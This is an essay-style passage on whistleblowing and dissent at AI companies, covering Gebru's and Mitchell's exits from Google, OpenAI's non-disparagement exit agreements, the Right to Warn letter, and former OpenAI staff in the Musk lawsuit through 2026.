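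On December 16 the Ethical AI team sent its own letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The team asked Google to remove Kacholia from its reporting line because she had allegedly excluded Bengio from the decision to dismiss Gebru (Dastin and Dave, 2020, *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing*). It also asked for apologies from Kacholia and Dean, an offer for Gebru to return at a higher level, and clear rules for sensitive research. NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* adds that the researchers asked Google not to punish anyone who had supported Gebru.

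The team's demands were much more specific than the petition's, as one would expect from a dozen people who worked together and knew the managers involved. Making them was also riskier, since Google could easily identify who was behind them.

### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell believed discrimination played a part in Gebru's departure. She wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept of incidents that might prove it. In January 2021 Google locked her account and said it was investigating why she had downloaded a large number of files and shared them with people outside the company. It fired her on February 19 for several violations of its conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration of confidential, business-sensitive documents". Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

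Both statements could be true. A company has good reason to stop employees from copying confidential files in bulk, whatever their motives. But De George's condition of documented evidence is hard for an employee to meet when the documents are in her employer's email system. A lawyer might have advised Mitchell to list the messages and ask a court to order Google to preserve and produce them. That would have been safer, but she would have had to sue first.

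On March 8 the group behind the 2018 walkout published another open letter, asking Congress and state legislatures for stronger whistleblower protection for AI researchers and other technology workers. The letter called existing law "wholly insufficient", as quoted in *Google Employees Demand Stronger Whistleblower Protections for AI Researchers* (Schweller, 2021). The group also urged academic conferences to reject papers that company lawyers had edited, and universities to refuse Google's money. Two days before her employment ended, Gebru had asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on whistleblower protection for AI ethics researchers, according to The Dissenter's *Google Employees Demand Whistleblower Protections After Retaliation Against AI Researchers*.

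The call had some support from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, which had just recommended government protection for workers who raise concerns about irresponsible AI development, VentureBeat reported. A typical whistleblower law might not have helped Gebru, however, because her paper revealed no crime or secret and drew mostly on published research. To cover her, a law would have had to protect publishing unwelcome findings as well as reporting wrongdoing. Existing employment law was more likely to protect her complaints about discrimination.

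### The letter from Congress

Also on December 16, nine Democratic members of Congress led by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Pichai. The other signatories included Senators Elizabeth Warren and Cory Booker. They asked how Google reduced bias in its large language models, what its policies were for publishing research, how it would investigate Gebru's departure further and what it was doing about diversity.

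Pichai had already promised staff a review of Gebru's departure. On February 19, the day it fired Mitchell, Google told employees that the inquiry was over and declined to say what it had found, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). In June 2021 Booker, Wyden and three other senators wrote again, urging Alphabet, Google's parent company, to commission an audit of its effects on racial equity. They cited Gebru's case among several others, as The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Google to conduct racial equity audit* reported. Clarke and nine House colleagues sent a matching letter later that month, according to the Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke. Democrats controlled both chambers by then, and a committee with jurisdiction could have considered a subpoena, but the letters were again requests that Alphabet could refuse.

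There are serious reasons for legislators not to question a company about one employee. Those who wrote to Google about Gebru had heard mostly from one side, and Google could hardly give a full answer without discussing a former employee's conduct and exposing colleagues who had spoken in confidence. A request from lawmakers also puts pressure on a company, especially when the government is suing it, as the Justice Department was suing Google over its market power. Either party could also send such letters. Republicans could have sent a similar one on behalf of James Damore, an engineer Google fired in 2017 after he wrote a memo arguing that biological differences partly explained the shortage of women in technology. A company that expected such letters might avoid hiring outspoken people.

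The blog post *Sternly Worded* (2020) instead questions why Google should have to answer to members of Congress about these issues. Its author thought the issues worthwhile but suspected that the members wanted to be seen doing something. Clarke and Booker could reply that they had tried legislation in 2019, when they sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The bill, which would have required companies to assess their algorithms for bias, had not become law.

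The best argument for the letter is that legislators depend on research from companies like Google. Governments considering rules for AI had cited studies showing that face analysis and other systems could be biased. Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organisation, according to an analysis cited by VentureBeat (2020). If its managers were removing unwelcome findings before publication, legislators would be writing laws on incomplete evidence, and the dismissal of a prominent researcher was one of the few signs of this that they could see.

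That argument justifies most of what the nine members asked. Questions about publication rules and biased models are directly relevant to legislation. The members could also reasonably ask how Google would investigate Gebru's departure, to test whether those rules worked. The demand that Google rehire her, which would have been much harder for the members to defend, came from her colleagues.

### What Google changed

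When the inquiry ended, Dean apologised for not having handled the matter "with more sensitivity". Google tied part of the pay of executives at vice president level and above to diversity goals, promised to streamline its publication process and introduced new procedures for sensitive departures. It also put Marian Croak, a Black engineering executive, in charge of its responsible AI teams, reporting directly to Dean. This appears to have taken Kacholia out of the Ethical AI team's reporting line, as the team had asked. The team had also asked to keep Bengio as its manager, but he soon left the company.

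A Google spokesperson told VentureBeat that the changes to diversity policy were not a response to any particular team. However, Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) says that "after a prominent researcher left", the company made its research review more consistent and transparent, appointed specialists to review certain departures and more than doubled the staff who work on retaining employees.

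The new research review was clearer but did not obviously give researchers more freedom. Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) describes a questionnaire, due by the end of June, to assess each project's risks and guide scientists through the process. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. A researcher might therefore learn of an objection sooner, and from a named person, but still be unable to publish. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, had already complained internally that lawyers' changes to a paper on language models played down the problems it reported, and he compared the changes to "Big Brother stepping in".

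Google did not rehire Gebru, and as of June 2021 it still maintained that she had resigned. "Stochastic Parrots" appeared at the conference in March with no author listed as a Google employee. That year a council of Google executives decided that research on large language models could continue "cautiously", but that Google should not launch any without a full ethical review. In May the company announced that it would make greater use of these models in its search engine and voice assistant.

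Google lost some goodwill over the dispute. The conference suspended Google's sponsorship, and some academics refused to review the company's papers. Luke Stark, a University of Western Ontario academic who studies AI's social effects, refused a Google grant worth $60,000. Dean admitted to a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

### Judging the email and the petition

Gebru sent her complaint to an internal staff list and did not publish it. Platformer obtained the email after she had lost access to her account. Before sending it, she had tried other routes, including meetings with Dean and a long written reply to the objections. Her evidence about the paper was first-hand, and Dean's email soon confirmed that he and Kacholia had made the decision and that Gebru had asked who was behind the feedback. Her claims about discrimination were broader and harder for outsiders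 to check, though Google could verify the hiring figure.

The email was weaker on fairness, because Gebru described leaders in general as hostile to people who advocate for under-represented groups, which left individual managers no specific charge to answer. Dean was not entirely fair to her either. He told staff that she had urged them to stop work on "critical" diversity programmes, when her most direct instruction was to stop writing documents. The email was unlikely to save the paper, since nobody on the list could overrule Kacholia and its tone made a compromise less likely. But her advice to look for outside pressure was shrewd, and fifteen days later the nine members of Congress wrote to Pichai.

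The people who signed the petition publicly accused Google, mostly over events they had not witnessed. Much of what they asked for was an explanation, which required only reasonable doubt, and Google had given them grounds for that by describing the paper first as approved and then as unacceptable. The petition also alleged "unprecedented research censorship", which required more evidence than most of them had in early December. Later that month, a Reuters investigation found that Google had pressed researchers to soften at least three other papers that year, which made the charge of censorship more credible but weakened the claim that it was unprecedented.

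The signatories went public within two days, well before they could have exhausted the channels inside Google, but they could fairly say that Gebru had already tried those channels and lost her job. They disclosed little confidential information, and there were enough of them to have a realistic chance of getting a response. They got an apology and new procedures. But Google did not release the findings of its inquiry, and in June 2021 it was still unclear whose objections had led Dean and Kacholia to reject the paper.

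## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

Unlike Timnit Gebru, who could criticise Google in public after she left, people who left OpenAI between 2019 and the spring of 2024 were seldom free to criticise the company. OpenAI asked them to promise never to disparage it and never to reveal the terms of that promise, and warned that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. Most signed, so few people outside the company knew about the agreements until Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, refused to sign.

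### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which entitle the holder to a share of the company's future profits. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* reproduces a thread in which *Vox* journalist Kelsey Piper explained that new employees agreed to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past events, and nobody Piper spoke to had thought much about the clause.

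The document they received on leaving went much further. OpenAI (2024) asked one departing employee to accept these terms, among others:

| Paragraph | What the employee accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | In return for signing, she keeps the units that have already vested. She gets nothing else. |
| 6 | She gives up almost every legal claim against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. |
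| 10 | She keeps the terms secret "now and forever", except from her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. |
| 11 | If she breaks the agreement, OpenAI can seek damages, a court order and the return of her units. |
| 14 | She makes no disparaging or derogatory statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise has no end date. |
| 24 | The agreement is void unless she signs it within seven days. |

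An employee who turns down severance pay to avoid making a non-disparagement promise like the one in paragraph 14 is no worse off than before, but OpenAI offered its staff only what they had already earned, so they stood to lose it by refusing. The promise also covered true statements, which can be disparaging but not defamatory.

Former staff who signed could still lose their units if they later broke the promise, and they often held those units for years. They could sell only at tender offers, in which a private company arranges for investors to buy equity from its staff, and OpenAI decided who took part. When one former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his units and instead told him that he would not be able to sell them at future offers. CNBC reported that in at least two offers OpenAI had let current staff sell up to $10 million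 worth each, but former staff only $2 million.

Suppose a researcher leaves with $6 million in vested units, the unit price stays the same, and OpenAI holds one offer a year with the $2 million limit. If the first offer comes six months after she leaves, she will sell the last of her units two and a half years after leaving. A critical post just before the first sale would put all $6 million at risk, and a post just before the last sale would still put $2 million at risk.

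A court might not have enforced the agreement. The joining paperwork did not specify what the release would contain, and courts are generally reluctant to enforce a promise made in return for something the person already had. OpenAI could have replied that staff accepted the condition when they accepted the units. A Californian employment lawyer told *Vox* that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A lawyer interviewed for *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024), who drafts such agreements, defended non-disparagement clauses as standard practice but thought a seven-day deadline unacceptable.

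People also kept quiet for reasons other than money. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had signed the release. She later wrote that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. She thought confidentiality agreements did more to discourage criticism, as did the informal ways a company can make life harder for a critic's friends and collaborators. But Barnes had sold her units the year before, and the threat probably mattered more to people who had most of their savings in OpenAI.

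### Kokotajlo and Leike leave

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as AI generally smarter than humans. The year before, he had raised his concerns with Sam Altman, the chief executive, and urged him to "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than his units, which made up about 85 percent of the family's net worth. He still had to keep OpenAI's secrets, but he had not promised to hide the exit terms.

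Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in mid-May. Their team was trying to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever praised the company when he left. Leike resigned in protest, writing on X on May 17 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

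The complaint about computing power was the easiest to check. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. *Fortune* reported that the Superalignment team never received its promised share. OpenAI later replied that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement gives this some support, since it said many teams would contribute, but it was about superintelligence, not safety in general. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, a fifth of its 2023 capacity would be less than 1 percent of its capacity three years later.

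### OpenAI releases its former staff

Piper reported OpenAI's exit terms on the same day that Leike explained his resignation. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that people had speculated so much about the resignations because "no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking". Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it.

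*Vox* then published documents that made this hard to believe. Altman had signed the 2023 papers that set up the company holding the units, and those papers gave OpenAI the power to cancel them. He may not have read the clause, but his signature makes him responsible for it. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February 2024, but Mowshowitz points out that it was still sending out documents with these terms on April 29. That spring, an OpenAI representative also refused to give one employee a second week to have the agreement reviewed.

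In late May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" any vested units, and that it did not intend to enforce the non-disparagement terms. It excepted agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. The release had some weaknesses:

- The exit agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties, and OpenAI had merely stated an intention. A former employee who relied on that statement would probably have had a good defence, but she might have had to pay a lawyer to make it.
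- OpenAI did not promise critics equal access to tender offers. It said that former staff had always been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which left out what they might say.
- Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, noticed that his email freed him to criticise the company but not to reveal that he had ever promised otherwise. He had to ask for permission to do that.

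Piper later said she was confident that OpenAI had released most people. Kokotajlo also kept his units, though he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign. He had tried to persuade the chief executive first, he disclosed no trade secrets, and anyone could check his complaint about the paperwork against the documents. His wider fear about how OpenAI would handle AGI was much harder to prove.

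### Anthropic's agreements

Piper had said that the other leading AI companies had no similar policies. The lawyer who spoke to Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to use non-disparagement agreements too, and was partly right. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they had to keep secret.

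Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied within days. He said that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. The company had begun removing the terms on June 1 because it now thought they conflicted with its mission. He said that anyone who had signed them was free to disclose that fact, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

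The threat was much weaker than OpenAI's, because people who refused to sign would lose severance pay rather than equity they had already earned. The secrecy was closer to OpenAI's. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had not made clear whether people could mention them, and people who are unsure will usually say nothing. His promise about enforcement also left doubt about criticism unrelated to safety.

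### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, lost his job in April 2024. In an interview that June with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was doing too little to stop spies, especially Chinese ones, from stealing its models and research secrets. He shared it inside the company, then sent it to the board after a major security incident. By his account, human resources then gave him a formal warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

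He said OpenAI told him that the memo was why he was being fired and not just warned. The official charge was leaking. Months earlier he had sent a document about safety to outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was confidential. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which he said was already public. He was close to his first vesting date, with nearly $1 million in equity at stake. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and he refused.

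OpenAI told *The New York Times* that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation". It disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board before he joined. The two accounts conflict on whether his concerns led to his dismissal, and outsiders cannot settle this without the personnel records. Sharing an internal document with outsiders can justify dismissal. But if the sensitive line was public, the offence was minor, and it is fair to ask why OpenAI was searching his messages.

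Aschenbrenner's case also raises the question of whether a board is an internal channel. Under Richard De George's conditions for going public, it is the last internal channel to try. Directors supervise the chief executive, so they need to hear from staff who think he is neglecting a danger, and telling them takes no information outside the company. OpenAI's board was especially suitable because it controlled a nonprofit whose purpose was to benefit humanity. Executives can reasonably ask staff to try their managers first, but by his own account Aschenbrenner had. He therefore used an internal channel and did not breach confidence by going to the board. It is less clear that the channel was useful. The BART engineers had also approached a director, and they lost their jobs once their managers found out. Few employees will take that risk unless directors can protect them or they can write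 anonymously.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to TIME, eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name, and he said he had nothing to warn about at his present or former employer. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent computer scientists, endorsed the letter.

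The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than the public about the dangers of their systems and have little obligation to share it. Current and former staff could tell people, but confidentiality agreements stop them, and ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
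2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let staff take concerns to the public and to those same bodies as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

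Platformer noted that Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had made only one specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, later wrote that Microsoft had reversed its denial and that it had tested the model in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it.

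In *The Open Letter*, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond called the legal protections necessary but thought the Right to Warn letter should have focused on the harms of AI. He thought the signatories could have said more about risks that were already public, even under their confidentiality agreements.

The fourth principle was the most controversial. The signatories accepted that people should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should use it first. Until then, employees should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". Read strictly, this lets someone at a company without such a process go straight to a newspaper, whereas De George would have sent her to her managers and the board. The letter also sets no threshold for how serious the risk must be or how good the evidence must be. It does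 not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and a company and its employee are likely to disagree about that.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the demand could do real harm. He supported some form of whistleblower protection, but said that this one would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that some of those secrets could be dangerous in themselves. He said staff who worried about catastrophe had always been free to talk about it in public, as long as they did not share confidential information. If they claimed a right to share that too, he feared that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, so the people best placed to notice a danger would know less about it.

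The signatories replied that the companies' safety commitments were voluntary and that outsiders could not tell whether they were being kept. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that an employee who found a broken commitment could report it only to the company that had broken it. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had also worked at OpenAI, said the aim was to get companies to create a process that people would really use, and that the possibility of public disclosure would give companies a reason to do so. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who had not signed, doubted that colleagues would exclude critics. She said people at her company included her in discussions of new products, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

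Achiam was right that the principle needed limits. A narrower version could have required a grave danger, strong evidence and a report to a regulator first. But his description of the existing bargain was too generous to OpenAI, which until two weeks earlier had been asking departing staff to give up even criticism based on public information.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

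In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported that they relied on the SEC's rule against impeding reports to the agency, so they did not have to prove that OpenAI's models were unsafe.

According to KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, OpenAI's agreements broke the law in four ways. Their non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. They required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also imposed secrecy on terms that were themselves illegal, and they made staff waive the money Congress had provided for whistleblowers.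 The SEC can pay a whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in a case worth more than $1 million, so the waiver could be expensive. The firm wanted the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for the improper ones and make it tell past and present staff about their rights.

The 2024 exit agreement supports some of these charges better than others. Paragraph 5 let former staff give information to any state or federal agency, so OpenAI could argue that it hadn't stopped anyone from writing to the SEC. However, paragraph 12 barred them from disclosing proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent, and did not repeat the exception. Paragraph 5 also made them waive money that an agency recovered on their behalf, which a cautious reader could take to include a whistleblower award. Such a confusing contract may deter people from reporting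 even if a lawyer could find the exception. The complaint also covered other agreements, including some that staff had to sign to get hired, according to Legal Dive.

The SEC had already acted against similar terms at a private company, fining Monolith Resources $225,000 in September 2023 for making departing staff waive whistleblower awards. In OpenAI's case, the whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC did not comment, and it generally keeps investigations confidential unless it brings a case.

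### The senators' letters

On July 22 Senator Brian Schatz, three other Democrats and an independent sent Altman twelve questions (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to commit to removing any other terms that could penalise critics, for example by excluding them from tender offers. They also asked whether OpenAI followed the anti-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

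Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on July 31. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that he pledged not to enforce the non-disparagement terms and stood by the promise of 20 percent of computing power for safety. He also described an anonymous "Integrity Line" for staff, which OpenAI had opened in March. He did not answer the question about tender offers, and instead repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

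The next day Charles Grassley, a Republican senator with a long record of supporting whistleblowers, sent his own letter. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and for details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, since the number would show whether staff believed they needed permission. His staff had already asked for documents twice in July. OpenAI had not yet provided them, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

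Altman responded publicly that OpenAI had "voided" the non-disparagement terms in May, along with its right to cancel vested equity. This was firmer than the company's May message, which said only that it did not intend to enforce the terms. It also gave former staff a public statement to quote if OpenAI ever reversed its position.

On August 8, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who used the line. They also asked which document would prevail if the employee handbook, which now allowed reports to government agencies, conflicted with someone's contract. Grassley later sponsored a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, cites AI companies' restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a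 reason for the bill.

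## Former OpenAI staff in court and before state attorneys general, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI could refuse to answer a senator, but state officials had the power to stop the restructuring it wanted in 2025. Its founders had set it up in 2015 as a charity, incorporated in Delaware and run from San Francisco, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a profit-making arm under the charity's control, and late in 2024 its leaders explored ending that control. According to Lawfare, OpenAI had effectively made a deal with California and Delaware to put its public mission above profit. The attorney general of either state could go to court to enforce that deal. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its mission. His legal position was weaker than that of the attorneys general. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit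 law, told Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, that donors who dislike what a charity does with their money can usually only stop giving. To get around that rule, a donor has to prove that the charity lied to get the donation.

### Twelve former employees ask to be heard

On April 11, 2025, twelve former employees asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was hearing Musk's case, to accept an amicus brief. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders, who had spoken up for the Right to Warn letter. The others were Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked on safety or policy. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented them.

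They argued that if the nonprofit gave up its controlling role, this "would fundamentally violate its mission", according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform into for-profit*. Much of the brief was first-hand, recounting meetings and memos in which OpenAI's leaders had made promises about the mission. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* adds that staff had turned down rival job offers. In effect, they argued that they too had contributed to OpenAI, through their labour, because of what it promised to be.

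The harshest allegations came from Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes his three-page declaration, which called Sam Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about how much he knew of the company's exit agreements. Markov concluded that Altman was probably also lying about OpenAI's charter, its published promise to use AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid a dangerous race, and called it "a smoke screen" for recruiting idealists. Altman's signature on the 2023 company papers gives some support to the allegation about the exit agreements. The allegation about the charter is an inference from Altman's character, and he could have misled staff about the agreements and still meant what the charter said.

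OpenAI did not respond to the allegations about Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It added that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, had the same structure. OpenAI's statement did not address the twelve's objection, which was that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear.

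Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief, writing in her order that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues". She was ruling on motions to dismiss, and at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they amount to a legal claim. The employees mainly offered knowledge of the facts, which was no use to her yet. She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, a small nonprofit that works on AI safety, while Musk was asking her to halt the restructuring. Judges consider the public interest in that kind of decision, and Encode had offered arguments about it without having inside knowledge. Former staff who want a court to rely on what they saw generally need one of the parties to call them as witnesses.

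### A letter to two attorneys general

Six days after the brief, a larger group wrote to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The signatories included legal scholars, nonprofit organisations and three Nobel laureates. Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* counted ten former OpenAI employees among them, while Fortune counted nine. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lessig signed, as did Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired four years earlier. The group also delivered the letter to OpenAI's board.

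"OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission," Not for Private Gain (2025) argued. The charity's purpose was to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, which building it would not by itself achieve. The signatories asked the attorneys general to stop the transfer of control to a for-profit enterprise. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that he worried about who would own and control the technology once it existed. The letter relied less on inside knowledge than the brief had, and it needed less because the attorneys general could demand OpenAI's records themselves.

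On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that its charitable mission "has remained its North Star", and that it had changed its structure to pursue that mission against competitors focused on private gain. In a follow-up, Not for Private Gain said the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but lacked detail. Under Delaware's default rules, the directors of a public benefit corporation may trade its mission off against shareholders' interests even if a nonprofit controls it.

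The attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring only after OpenAI had made 20 concessions, set out in memoranda of understanding. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) identifies the most important as the requirement that the company's directors put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety and security decisions. The nonprofit also kept the power to appoint those directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The signatories still considered the outcome "inherently contrary" to the mission, but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

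It is unclear how much of this the letter achieved. Delaware's attorney general had already filed her own brief in Musk's case, so at least one of the two officials already knew about the issue. Still, the final terms addressed the signatories' central complaint, and they had chosen their audience well. OpenAI badly wanted both attorneys general not to object, which gave the two officials leverage that the senators who wrote to Altman in 2024 lacked.

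### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025, accusing him of bad-faith tactics to slow it down. Later that year, it used Musk's suit to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised it. At least seven said they had received subpoenas. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names six, among them Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, which had led a petition asking Bonta to block the restructuring. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had published an open letter about the restructuring, also received one. In many of the subpoenas, OpenAI asked whether Musk funded or worked with the group. It also asked for the names of everyone who had ever funded the group, and for all the group's documents and communications about the restructuring.

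Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented this as routine fact-finding, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Particle News reports his reason was that several groups had become active critics after Musk challenged the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know whether they had coordinated with him and who was funding their campaigns. These are fair questions in a lawsuit where OpenAI accused Musk of using every means available to harm it. If Musk had secretly funded a dozen supposedly independent critics, that would be relevant to the countersuit.

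The recipients said that OpenAI could have found out much more easily whether Musk funded them. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, wrote that if the company had simply asked, he would have replied "man I wish". According to The Decoder, he suspected that OpenAI wanted to bury his group in paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general decided. Insurers later refused to cover the Midas Project, which he blamed on news coverage of the subpoena. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had three full-time employees, received two subpoenas in early August, one for Encode and one addressed to him personally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces Calvin's account, in which he called this the most stressful period of his professional life.

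Only Encode had taken part in Musk's case, by filing its brief, and it denied any contact with him. The question about Musk's money was therefore legitimate, but the demand for every funder and every document about the restructuring went well beyond it. A recipient has to pay a lawyer to object to a subpoena, and whatever OpenAI intended, that cost falls hardest on small groups.

The most striking criticism came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote on X that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and that the subpoenas did not seem great to him. In 2024 he had said that staff were already free to criticise in public without disclosing secrets. His post used that freedom, accusing no individual and relying on what the subpoenas' recipients had already published. He thought the post might end his career despite his seniority, which suggests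 that the freedom was less comfortable to use than he had made it sound.

### Witnesses and documents at trial

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk sought more than $130 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, not for himself. He also wanted the judge to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). Former staff could therefore discuss safety only where it bore on whether OpenAI had kept to its charitable purpose.

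Rosie Campbell, apparently the Rosemary Campbell of the rejected brief, was now able to testify before a jury. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products. Late in 2024, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and she found no other job there that would let her continue the work. She said it would be difficult to achieve the mission without that work.

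OpenAI's lawyer then asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". People who sign open letters rarely have to answer that question. OpenAI argued that it could not shape AGI without the money to build it, and Campbell told the jury directly that she did not accept this.

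Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that when a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". An oath matters most for specific claims like this one. Other people could have contradicted her, including the lawyers whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported, and a false answer could have exposed her to prosecution, whereas a sentence about a company's culture in an open letter carries neither risk.

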